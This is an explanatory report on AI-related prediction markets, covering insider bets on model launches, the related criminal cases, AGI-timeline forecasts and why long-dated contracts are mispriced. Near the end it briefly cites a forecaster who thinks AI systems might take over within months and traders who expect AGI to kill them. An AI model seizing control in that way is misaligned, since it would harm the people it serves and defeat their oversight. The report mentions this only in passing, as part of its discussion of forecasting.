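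Both exchanges have listed contracts on the top score. In spring 2026, Kalshi's traders gave a 46% chance that the top score would reach 1,550 before July and a 30% chance that it would reach 1,575. It was still below both levels in late November, so both contracts probably settled No and the traders had expected too high a score. Those contracts had drawn $77,000. Polymarket's contract on a score of 1,540 by the end of September had drawn about $3,000 from 55 traders when Polymarket Explorer recorded it.

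## Release-date contracts and trading on inside information

A new model can change the winner of a monthly leaderboard contract within days, so traders also bet on when the next model will come out. A company's staff may already know the date, because they usually see the launch plan before the public does. If they trade on it, prices may become more accurate, but other traders may decide not to participate.

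### The GPT-4 markets on Manifold

Manifold's play-money markets on GPT-4's release date are an early example. According to *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4*, a review by a Manifold employee, traders at the end of 2022 expected OpenAI to release the model soon. They lost confidence in the new year and regained some in February 2023, when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot. On March 9, Andreas Braun, chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, said at an event that the release was imminent, and the price jumped. GPT-4 came out five days later.

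The reviewer also noticed large bets on Yes throughout February. At both of the regular social gatherings the reviewer attended, someone claimed to be trading on inside information about GPT-4. These traders used anonymous accounts, so the reviewer could not tell whether the large bets were theirs. One of them had staked everything on a release by a certain date and reportedly lost when the launch slipped, though that trader may well have known OpenAI's original plan.

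Inside knowledge had little visible effect on two other GPT-4 markets. The price on whether Bing was already running GPT-4 stayed at 50–60%, even though Bing was running it and some staff at Microsoft and OpenAI must have known. In the "Monty Fall" market, traders wrongly expected GPT-4 to solve the puzzle. Anyone with early access could have tried the puzzle on the model and seen it fail, but either nobody with access traded or too few did to stop the price from rising.

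The reviewer points out that insiders who place one big order earn less than they could, because the order makes the price spike. They would earn more with a standing offer to buy just above the current price, which would let them buy from everyone who disagrees while the price barely moves. Other people may therefore learn very little from the price when insiders trade in the most profitable way.

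### Suspicious bets on real launches

Polymarket lists contracts on whether a model will be released by a deadline and on whether it will be released on a particular day. According to Struct, a contract on Google releasing Gemini 3.0 by a deadline in late 2025 drew $6 million in volume from 3,568 traders, while one on the single day of November 17 drew $497,000 from 448. Both contracts required Google to open the model to the public. An open beta or waiting list was enough, but a closed test was not. Under the same wording, Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 would not have counted as a release, because only selected testers could use it at first.

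Some bets on launches look as if the traders knew the date in advance. The Information reported such trades on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* gives figures from Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, for bets on OpenAI's web browser. An earlier Gizmodo article covers bets on Gemini 3.0.

| Launch | Who bet | Money | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
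| OpenAI's browser, 2025 | 13 new wallets | $309,486 staked | Wallets opened within 40 hours of the launch |
| Gemini 3.0, November 2025 | One account, AlphaRaccoon | Over $150,000 profit | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | Four accounts | Over $13,000 profit | In the week before the launch |

Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as likely to come from someone with inside knowledge of OpenAI. The positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and OpenAI's video generator, Sora.

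In the only confirmed case at an AI company, OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 after an internal investigation found that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The company did not name the employee. Gizmodo's report does not identify the contracts involved or link the person to any of the 60 wallets.

The other cases rest on patterns in the trading, which can mislead. If each of the 3,568 traders on the Gemini contract had picked a launch day at random from 50 possible days, about 71 would have been right. Luck is a less likely explanation for the 13 new wallets that staked an average of almost $24,000 each just before a launch. But one person could own all of them, and Gizmodo doesn't report how many other new wallets bet on the wrong date.

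Win rates can also mislead if the prices traders paid are ignored. Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that about 85% of the trades flagged by Polysights, a tool for spotting insiders, won. That would be remarkable if the traders had paid 20 cents per contract, but a price of 85 cents already implies about that win rate. Dubach also describes a second detection system, from Compound AI, which found accounts "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates", including at least one that traded only OpenAI events.

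Academic work on suspected insiders also has problems. *ForesightFlow* (2026) counts several OpenAI launches among the documented cases. It also describes six new wallets that made about $1.2 million by buying at prices as low as ten cents before the US and Israel struck Iran in February 2026. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) gives the same details but links them to an Iranian strike on Israel in October 2024. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) tested standard methods of inferring whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. The methods were right about half the time on Polymarket, no better than chance, which badly distorts estimates of the amount of informed trading.

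The AlphaRaccoon account has the clearest link to an AI company. In May 2026, US prosecutors said it belonged to Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google. But the trades they describe concern Google's "Year in Search", its annual list of the most-searched people. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, does not mention Gemini. According to Gizmodo, the account's Gemini bet was also much less lopsided than some of its search bets, so traders may already have favoured the right date.

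### What inside trades did to prices

Scott Alexander argues in *Mantic Monday* that insider trading is bad for traders but good for people who want information, because it should only make prices more accurate. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, similarly told Axios in 2025 that the exchange "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

An insider's profits give some idea of how wrong prices were. If every contract the insider bought went on to pay $1, then

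average price paid = stake / (stake + profit)

The calculation works best for a case outside AI. Prosecutors say that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army soldier, used classified information to bet on the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*, he staked $33,034 and made about $409,881, which implies an average price of about 7 cents. While he was buying, the price implied that the event was very unlikely. His trades may have raised the price afterwards, but he made the last of them only hours before the raid.

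Spagnuolo allegedly risked about $2.75 million to make $1.2 million, which implies an average price of about 70 cents. For most of that money, prices already favored the correct outcome. The exception was the bet on the singer D4vd, who topped the 2025 list. The account gained nearly 20 times its stake on him, which implies a price of around 5 cents.

Even accurate inside data can mislead traders if it is early. According to *Google employee charged with using confidential search data*, an Associated Press report carried by WCBI, Spagnuolo allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would top the list, and bet on D4vd only after Google's internal figures changed. His first trades would have pushed the price away from the correct outcome, as would those of the Manifold trader who lost on GPT-4's delay.

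It is unclear whether the suspicious bets on AI launches gave the public any information, because the prices in the days before the Gemini 3.0 and GPT-5.2 launches are unconfirmed. The bets can't have given much notice, since the wallets that bet on the browser launch were less than two days old when it happened, and the GPT-5.2 bets came within the week before that launch. Insiders have good reason to wait, because a late bet ties up money for less time and carries less risk of a delay. A rival company might be able to use 40 hours' notice of a new browser, but few other people could.

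### Whether other traders leave

The economist Eric Zitzewitz, quoted by Dubach, says prediction markets "require loads of uninformed investors to function". Insiders profit at the expense of whoever takes the other side of their trades, including market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. Market makers can protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices.

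Suppose a launch contract has a 40% chance of paying, and a tenth of traders know the outcome while the rest buy or sell at random. If the answer is Yes, 55 of every 100 traders will buy: the 10 who know, and half of the other 90. If it is No, 45 will. After someone buys, the chance of Yes is therefore

(0.40 × 0.55) / (0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.45) = 45%

A market maker who sells a contract for less than 45 cents will lose money on average. The same calculation for a trader who sells to the market maker gives the most the market maker should pay.

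| Traders who know the outcome | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| 10% | 35 cents | 45 cents |
| 30% | 26 cents | 55 cents |

An outsider who has studied the question and thinks the chance is 50% can still buy at 45 cents, but has no reason to buy at 55. The market price then won't reflect what that person knows. But the example also supports Alexander's argument. With 10% insiders, ten more purchases than sales would raise the market maker's estimate from 40% to about 83%, if the market maker knows the share of insiders.

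Traders do not appear to have left so far. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites a study of Kalshi by Bartlett and O'Hara, who found that the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider where insiders were a bigger problem. Market makers earned more there because ordinary traders kept overbetting one side. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that Polymarket's daily users more than tripled in a year to over 150,000, a period that included several of these scandals. But many of the new users probably came to bet on sports, so the growth is weak evidence about whether people who would research an AI launch have stayed.

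Some traders try to profit from insiders by copying them. ACDC describes bots that look for signs of insider trading and alert people to bet in the same markets. According to Dubach, one copying bot reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 during the Maduro operation. Copying should move prices faster when the insider is right. It also lets a dishonest trader open a few new wallets, buy, wait for the bots to follow and then sell.

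Some insiders can also affect the outcome they bet on. An employee who has bet against a launch by Friday might find a reason to delay it until Monday. None of the suspicious AI bets involved a changed launch date, but a similar case arose in politics. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* describes action by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) against the former congressman over a contract on the State of the Union address. The commission found that he traded while able to influence the outcome and misled the public about his travel plans to move the price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reviews earlier research, which largely found that manipulation doesn't necessarily make prices less accurate. But that research mostly studied attempts to move a price through trading, which other traders can correct, unlike a decision to postpone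 a launch.

### Company rules and criminal charges

The exchanges used to differ sharply in how they handled insider trading. Kalshi says that it bans the practice, checks its users' identities and runs its own surveillance system. In early 2026 it banned two people, one of them a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast. The editor had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success and then lost their job, according to *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* (Pollard, 2026). At that time, Polymarket's international site did not check identities, and its terms did not specifically mention insider trading. Polymarket has since rewritten its rules and now says it prohibits insider trading and refers illegal trading to the authorities, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*.

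OpenAI forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Google called Spagnuolo's alleged bets a serious breach of its policies and put him on leave. Google said he had used a tool available to all employees, whereas the FBI said he had abused "elevated access". If Google is right, a very large number of employees could have placed the same bets.

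US law allows some trading on private information. Farmers, for example, may trade grain futures based on what they know about their own crops. The CFTC's rule generally requires prosecutors to show that the trader broke an existing duty, such as a promise of confidentiality to an employer. An OpenAI engineer who bets on a secret launch date probably breaks such a promise, but a stranger who overhears the date in a restaurant probably does not.

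In April 2026, Van Dyke became the first person indicted on US federal charges of insider trading on a prediction market. He has pleaded not guilty. Spagnuolo's case followed in May and was the first against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). He faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC has sued him separately. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) reported a third case in September. None of the three cases concerns the launch of an AI model.

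Courts have not settled whether the commodities charge applies to these contracts. The charge requires the contract to be a "swap", meaning its event must have a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains that in late October a judge refused to dismiss the charges Van Dyke had challenged but left that question for later. In November, another New York judge found that sports contracts on Novig, a smaller exchange, were not swaps, according to The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026). A Google or OpenAI launch has a much more obvious commercial consequence than a football match, so a contract on a launch would probably fit the definition more easily.

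On September 2, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss his case, arguing that he was just gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). There is no sign of a ruling yet. The law firm Akin Gump points out that the case also tests how far US law reaches, since he lives in Switzerland and allegedly traded on Polymarket's international site.

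Wire fraud does not depend on the definition of a swap, but the stolen information has to count as property. In Van Dyke's case, the judge accepted that military plans qualified because they were valuable to the military. Prosecutors say Google's search data was valuable partly because an early leak would have spoiled a coordinated launch. They could make the same argument about an AI model's release date.

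### Unpublished benchmark scores

No publicly reported case of insider trading involves a bet on an AI benchmark score, but developers and outside testers know a model's results before the public does and could trade on them. For them, an unpublished score is also safer to bet on than a launch date, because the result already exists and a delay matters only if it runs past the contract's deadline.

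The small sums involved may explain why no such case has appeared. Kalshi's contracts on Humanity's Last Exam drew far too little money to be worth risking a job at an AI company. The monthly leaderboard contracts are much larger, so they are more tempting to anyone who has seen a private Arena test.

The International Mathematical Olympiad market on Manifold, which uses play money, offers a partial test. OpenAI's staff and graders knew that its model had reached a gold-medal score before the company announced it, but the price was still below 50% at the time of the announcement. If any of them traded, their trades had little effect on the price. The leaked report of Google DeepMind's silver-level result seems to have moved the price more the year before.

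Inside information about capabilities could give the public more warning than a leaked launch date. Bing was running GPT-4 weeks before OpenAI released it, so people at both companies had weeks to test what it could do. But they could only have told traders about a model that already existed. A contract on next year's scores also depends on models that nobody has trained yet, and AI company staff have to forecast how those will score like everyone else, though with better data.

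## Questions on the arrival of general AI

The most quoted AI forecasts, which predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, are also the hardest to check. AGI loosely means a system that can do most of the mental work that people do. None of the main questions has settled, so the forecasts can't yet be scored for accuracy. We can still check how the questions define AGI, how the predicted dates have moved, and whether a trader who knew a price was wrong would have any reason to correct it.

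### Four tests for one system

Two of these questions are on Metaculus, the forecasting poll. The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), which now has about 1,800 forecasters. Anthony (2020), the user who wrote it, chose four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists the tests.

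| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal |
| Common sense | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to |
| Exam | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
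| Video game | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play |

One system has to do all of this. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it sees while playing, so a company can't bundle four specialist programs. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote.

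In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that the video game was the only requirement left to meet. He credited GPT-4.5 with meeting the conversation requirement, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. However, a single model must meet all four requirements for the question to resolve.

People could also dispute whether a model has passed each test. Metaculus's administrators expect well-informed judges who are trying to identify the machine. A judge could do so by asking how to make a chemical weapon and getting a lecture in reply. Current models can reach the required SAT score, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, and companies rarely say exactly what they trained on.

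Nobody is organising the conversation test either. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019. Metaculus' separate question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 and resolved as ambiguous.

### Why the date moved back, and then forward

In early 2020 the crowd expected weakly general AI in 2050. According to The Decoder, the median forecast later moved to October 2042 and then, within about a year, to January 2026. That month passed without a qualifying system. One such miss doesn't show that the forecasts were poor, because a median should turn out too early about half the time.

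| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | Wait from that date | First general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | May 2027 | About 22 months | |
| August 31, 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | |
| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 months | |
| June 20, 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 |
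| October 26, 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved 16 months later, although benchmark scores rose quickly. Most of this shift can be explained by time passing without its arrival, rather than by forecasters losing faith in AI progress. In August 2025, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival before January 9, 2026, 25% between then and April 2027, and 25% between April 2027 and June 2030. Once the January date had passed, a forecaster who had learned nothing else would have ruled out the first period and found the median of the remaining 75%. That median would fall midway through the probability assigned to April 2027 to June 2030, or around November 2028 if that probability is spread evenly. The actual median in July 2026 was slightly earlier.

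The other Metaculus question, on the first "general" AI system, also provides evidence against the idea that forecasters lost faith in AI progress. The system it describes must be much more capable, so doubts about progress should have pushed its forecast date later too. From October 2025 to July 2026, that date moved earlier by eight months, while the date for the weaker system moved later by ten months.

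Doubts about whether anyone will run the tests fit this pattern better. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% in March 2025, with 268 traders. One of them staked 500 mana on No, citing the requirement for a single system and the inclusion of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game. AI companies would earn little by teaching their best models to play it. The forecasters' own explanations don't help explain the pattern. In October 2025, the main factors listed beside the question included a Chinese war over Taiwan and a joke about AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna.

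Both medians then moved earlier, by almost a year for weakly general AI and about two years for general AI. In the October 2026 reading, Metaculus gives a 25% chance that the first qualifying system dates from before September 23, 2026, which was already a month in the past. A past date can be valid because the official date is when the system's abilities first became public, even if the ruling comes later. Out-of-date forecasts don't explain it, because the 25% point was at November 2026 in June and forecasters have since moved it earlier. Many of them apparently think that a system already announced may qualify once someone checks it.

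### How much depends on the definition

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* is a play-money copy of the stronger Metaculus question and quotes some of that question's criteria. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose the machine. The full Metaculus list also includes a complex manual task, so a system that could do all office work would still fail without a robot body.

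The expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute uses a different definition. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
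|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2026 | One system passes four tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | Stricter tests, including a manual task | 2033 |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Systems beat top professionals in all non-physical work | 2050 |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Comparing forecasts within one group best shows the effect of the definition alone. On Metaculus in June 2026, the forecasts for the two definitions were nearly five years apart. The two researcher figures, which the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* takes from a single survey, are 69 years apart. According to the review, full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to work. That doesn't explain the whole gap, since the review also finds that different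 framings of the same definition can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. Some respondents were probably reacting to the words "full automation" more than to a definition.

Comparing the expert panel with Metaculus is harder because the people differ as well as the definitions. Neither definition is simply stricter, either. The panel's covers far more kinds of work, while the Metaculus one includes a physical task. The panel's date also comes with a condition that people often leave out when they quote it. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median if it does. Together, these answers give a 40% chance by 2050:

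0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

Under the same condition, the median expert's date for 75% probability was 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall median is about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their conditional median was 2047.

Forecasters would still disagree to some extent if they shared a definition. The same review says that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In November 2026, after METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, several prominent forecasters moved their dates much earlier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who had given AI an 8% chance of olympiad gold, now thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027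 at somewhat under 50%, and thought many people were only catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier. Question wording doesn't explain the gap between those views and a median forecast of 2050.

A system that passes all the tests might also be less capable than the term AGI suggests. The tasks in both Metaculus questions are short, so a system could complete them and still be unable to run a project for a month. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which had only seven traders, the probability stood at 76% that the market's creator will hesitate to use the term AGI for the system that settles the stronger question.

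### Contracts that people trade

There is little evidence from real-money markets. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kalshi's price for OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030 was 40% and Polymarket's price for AGI by 2027 was 9%. It doesn't give either contract's definition of AGI or trading volume. It also reports that Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which works out at roughly 31% by 2030. Kalshi's figure for OpenAI alone was therefore higher than the Metaculus figure for any company. The most likely reason is that Kalshi's definition of AGI is easier to meet.

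Play-money markets have more traders. Manifold's *AGI When?*, which resolves based on a high-quality Turing test, had about 1,100 traders and an expected year of 2038 in March 2026. The play-money copy of the stronger Metaculus question had only 23 traders and an expected year of 2036 in April. Both years are averages, and a small chance of a very late arrival pulls an average later than a median. An average of 2036 and a Metaculus median of 2033 may therefore reflect much the same beliefs.

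Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* calls for an exam in which three experts spend two hours questioning a machine and three graduate students, choosing questions that favour the students, and a neutral judge grades the answers blind. Unusually, if nobody runs the exam, the market resolves according to its creator's estimate of whether an existing system could pass. This avoids an automatic No, but traders who put the probability at 74% were partly forecasting one person's opinion.

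### What ten years of waiting does to a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived, and a well-informed trader knows that the chance is 60%. The trader could instead earn 5% a year somewhere safe. A dollar in ten years is worth about 61 cents today, so the most the trader should pay for Yes is

0.60 / 1.05^10 = 36.8 cents

A No contract has a 40% chance of paying, so it is worth 24.6 cents today, and buying it makes sense only when Yes costs more than 75.4 cents. If Yes costs between 37 and 75 cents, a trader who knows the correct probability gains nothing by buying either contract and holding it until the question resolves.

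| Time to settlement | Buy Yes below | Buy No when Yes is above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59.3 cents | 60.5 cents | 1.2 cents |
| 1 year | 57.1 cents | 61.9 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 5 years | 47.0 cents | 68.7 cents | 21.6 cents |
| 10 years | 36.8 cents | 75.4 cents | 38.6 cents |

The width of the gap depends only on the interest rate and the wait, so it would be the same if the true chance were 20%. The same calculation can also start from a price and give the range of beliefs consistent with it. At Kalshi's price of 40 cents, with four years to go and no interest on the stake, anyone who believed the chance was between about 27% and 49% had no reason to trade, so the price is a far less exact estimate than "40%" suggests.

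Early payment pushes up prices on long AGI contracts. A contract on AGI "by" some date can pay Yes as soon as AGI arrives, but can pay No only at the deadline. If Yes would pay after five years on average, it is worth about 47 cents instead of 37, while No is still worth under 25.

A trader can sell before settlement, which helps if other people soon come to agree with the trader. But the next buyer also has to wait, and will want a discount for waiting. Pricing mistakes therefore tend to last until the deadline is close, when a correct forecast is least useful.

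An exchange can reduce this gap by paying interest on stakes, as Kalshi has done. Paying the full 5% eliminates it, while paying 3% when traders could get 5% elsewhere shrinks the ten-year gap from about 39 cents to about 17. Exchanges can also lend traders part of their stake back, as Manifold has at times done with mana. This is simple with play money, but a real-money exchange has to recover the loans from traders who turn out to be wrong. Play-money sites could also create a separate currency for each settlement year. If 10 mana today bought 100 mana payable in 2050, a 100-mana bet on 2050 would tie up only 10 of today's mana.

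Forecasting polls tie up no money, so they avoid this gap. But they have a milder version of the same problem, because forecasters who answer a question about the 2030s may wait a decade to learn whether they earned any points.

### Winning a bet on the end of the world

Some traders who expect AGI soon also expect it to kill them, so a Yes contract may pay out when they cannot spend the money. If the trader in the example sees a 10% chance of being unable to spend the payout whenever AGI arrives, the most that Yes is worth to them falls from 36.8 to about 33 cents. If AGI made traders extremely wealthy, the effect would be similar, because an extra dollar would matter little to them. Hedging has the opposite effect, since a translator who fears losing work to AI might overpay for Yes as insurance.

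Scoring works even less well for questions about extinction. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. Someone who answered 50% could not collect points for being right, because no forecasters would be alive. Metaculus asks people to give their true beliefs anyway, and many probably do, even though the scoring gives them no incentive to.

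Two people can get around this if the optimist pays in advance. In 2017 Bryan Caplan, the economist from the exam bet, gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he still benefits because he can spend the money before the world ends. An exchange would struggle to offer such bets to strangers, because it would have to collect from losers who had received their money years earlier.

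### Pushing a distant price

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people with a stake in AI companies may want to distort prices in AGI markets to influence public beliefs about timelines. It adds that well-funded traders could do this most easily where trading is thin and settlement is far away. For example, an investor about to sell shares in an AI company might want newspapers to report a 70% chance of AGI within ten years, while a company hoping to avoid regulation might prefer 20%.

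The interest calculation makes the warning more serious. If the true chance is 60%, a manipulator could move a ten-year contract from 45 to 70 cents, and well-informed traders would still have no reason to bet against the move and hold until settlement. If the contract settled in three months, those traders would profit by pushing the price back.

There is no documented case of anyone deliberately pushing the price of an AGI contract, though prices sometimes move for no clear reason. The expected year in Manifold's *AGI When?* rose from 2038 in March 2026 to 2046 in May, while the Metaculus medians hardly moved. Nothing suggests that an AI company was involved, and the change may have come from a dispute among traders over how the market would treat an arrival after 2049. One trader who had bet everything on "after 2025" was afraid of losing it all if AGI came in 2051. The closest real example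 of a deliberate push is the Intrade trader who spent millions betting on Mitt Romney in 2012, though his motive is unknown.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet on slow progress

People who disagree about AGI can avoid some of the wait by betting on nearer events. Matthew Barnett, who bet on AI against Caplan, took the cautious side in an earlier wager. He and another AI researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, offered even odds to people who expected AGI soon. They would win if no more than one of seven things happened by January 1, 2026:

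- a score above 80% on every task in MMLU
- a training run that used more than 10^30 calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices
- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- gold in the IMO Grand Challenge
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed
- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles

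Even odds would be fair if the seven events were independent and each had about a 23% chance of happening. The events were not independent, since better language models would help with at least three of them, but the figure still shows that it would take little progress for the pair to lose.

In early 2025, a play-money market on Manifold gave them an 8% chance of winning. Barnett commented there that they would very probably lose unless "something weird" happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. He explained that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. He hadn't realised that extending past trends already predicted a loss unless progress slowed down a lot.

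The bet's final settlement is unconfirmed. The best MATH score had reached 94.8% by January 2025, which appears to meet one of the bet's conditions, and he loses if one more is met. The gold-medal results at the July 2025 olympiad seem to meet a second. But the bet specifies the IMO Grand Challenge, whose original rules required an open-source system, and neither winning model was open-source.

Questions that resolve sooner can also expose bad long-range forecasts. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that an AI system seems to have done so in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof. If the proof holds, the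 researchers' median was about 28 years too late. That is a reason to doubt the panel's forecast of 2050, particularly as its forecasts for 2026 were also too low.

Accuracy in AI Digest's 2025 survey was only weakly related to how soon participants expected human-level AI, so the people who predict the earliest dates are not necessarily right.
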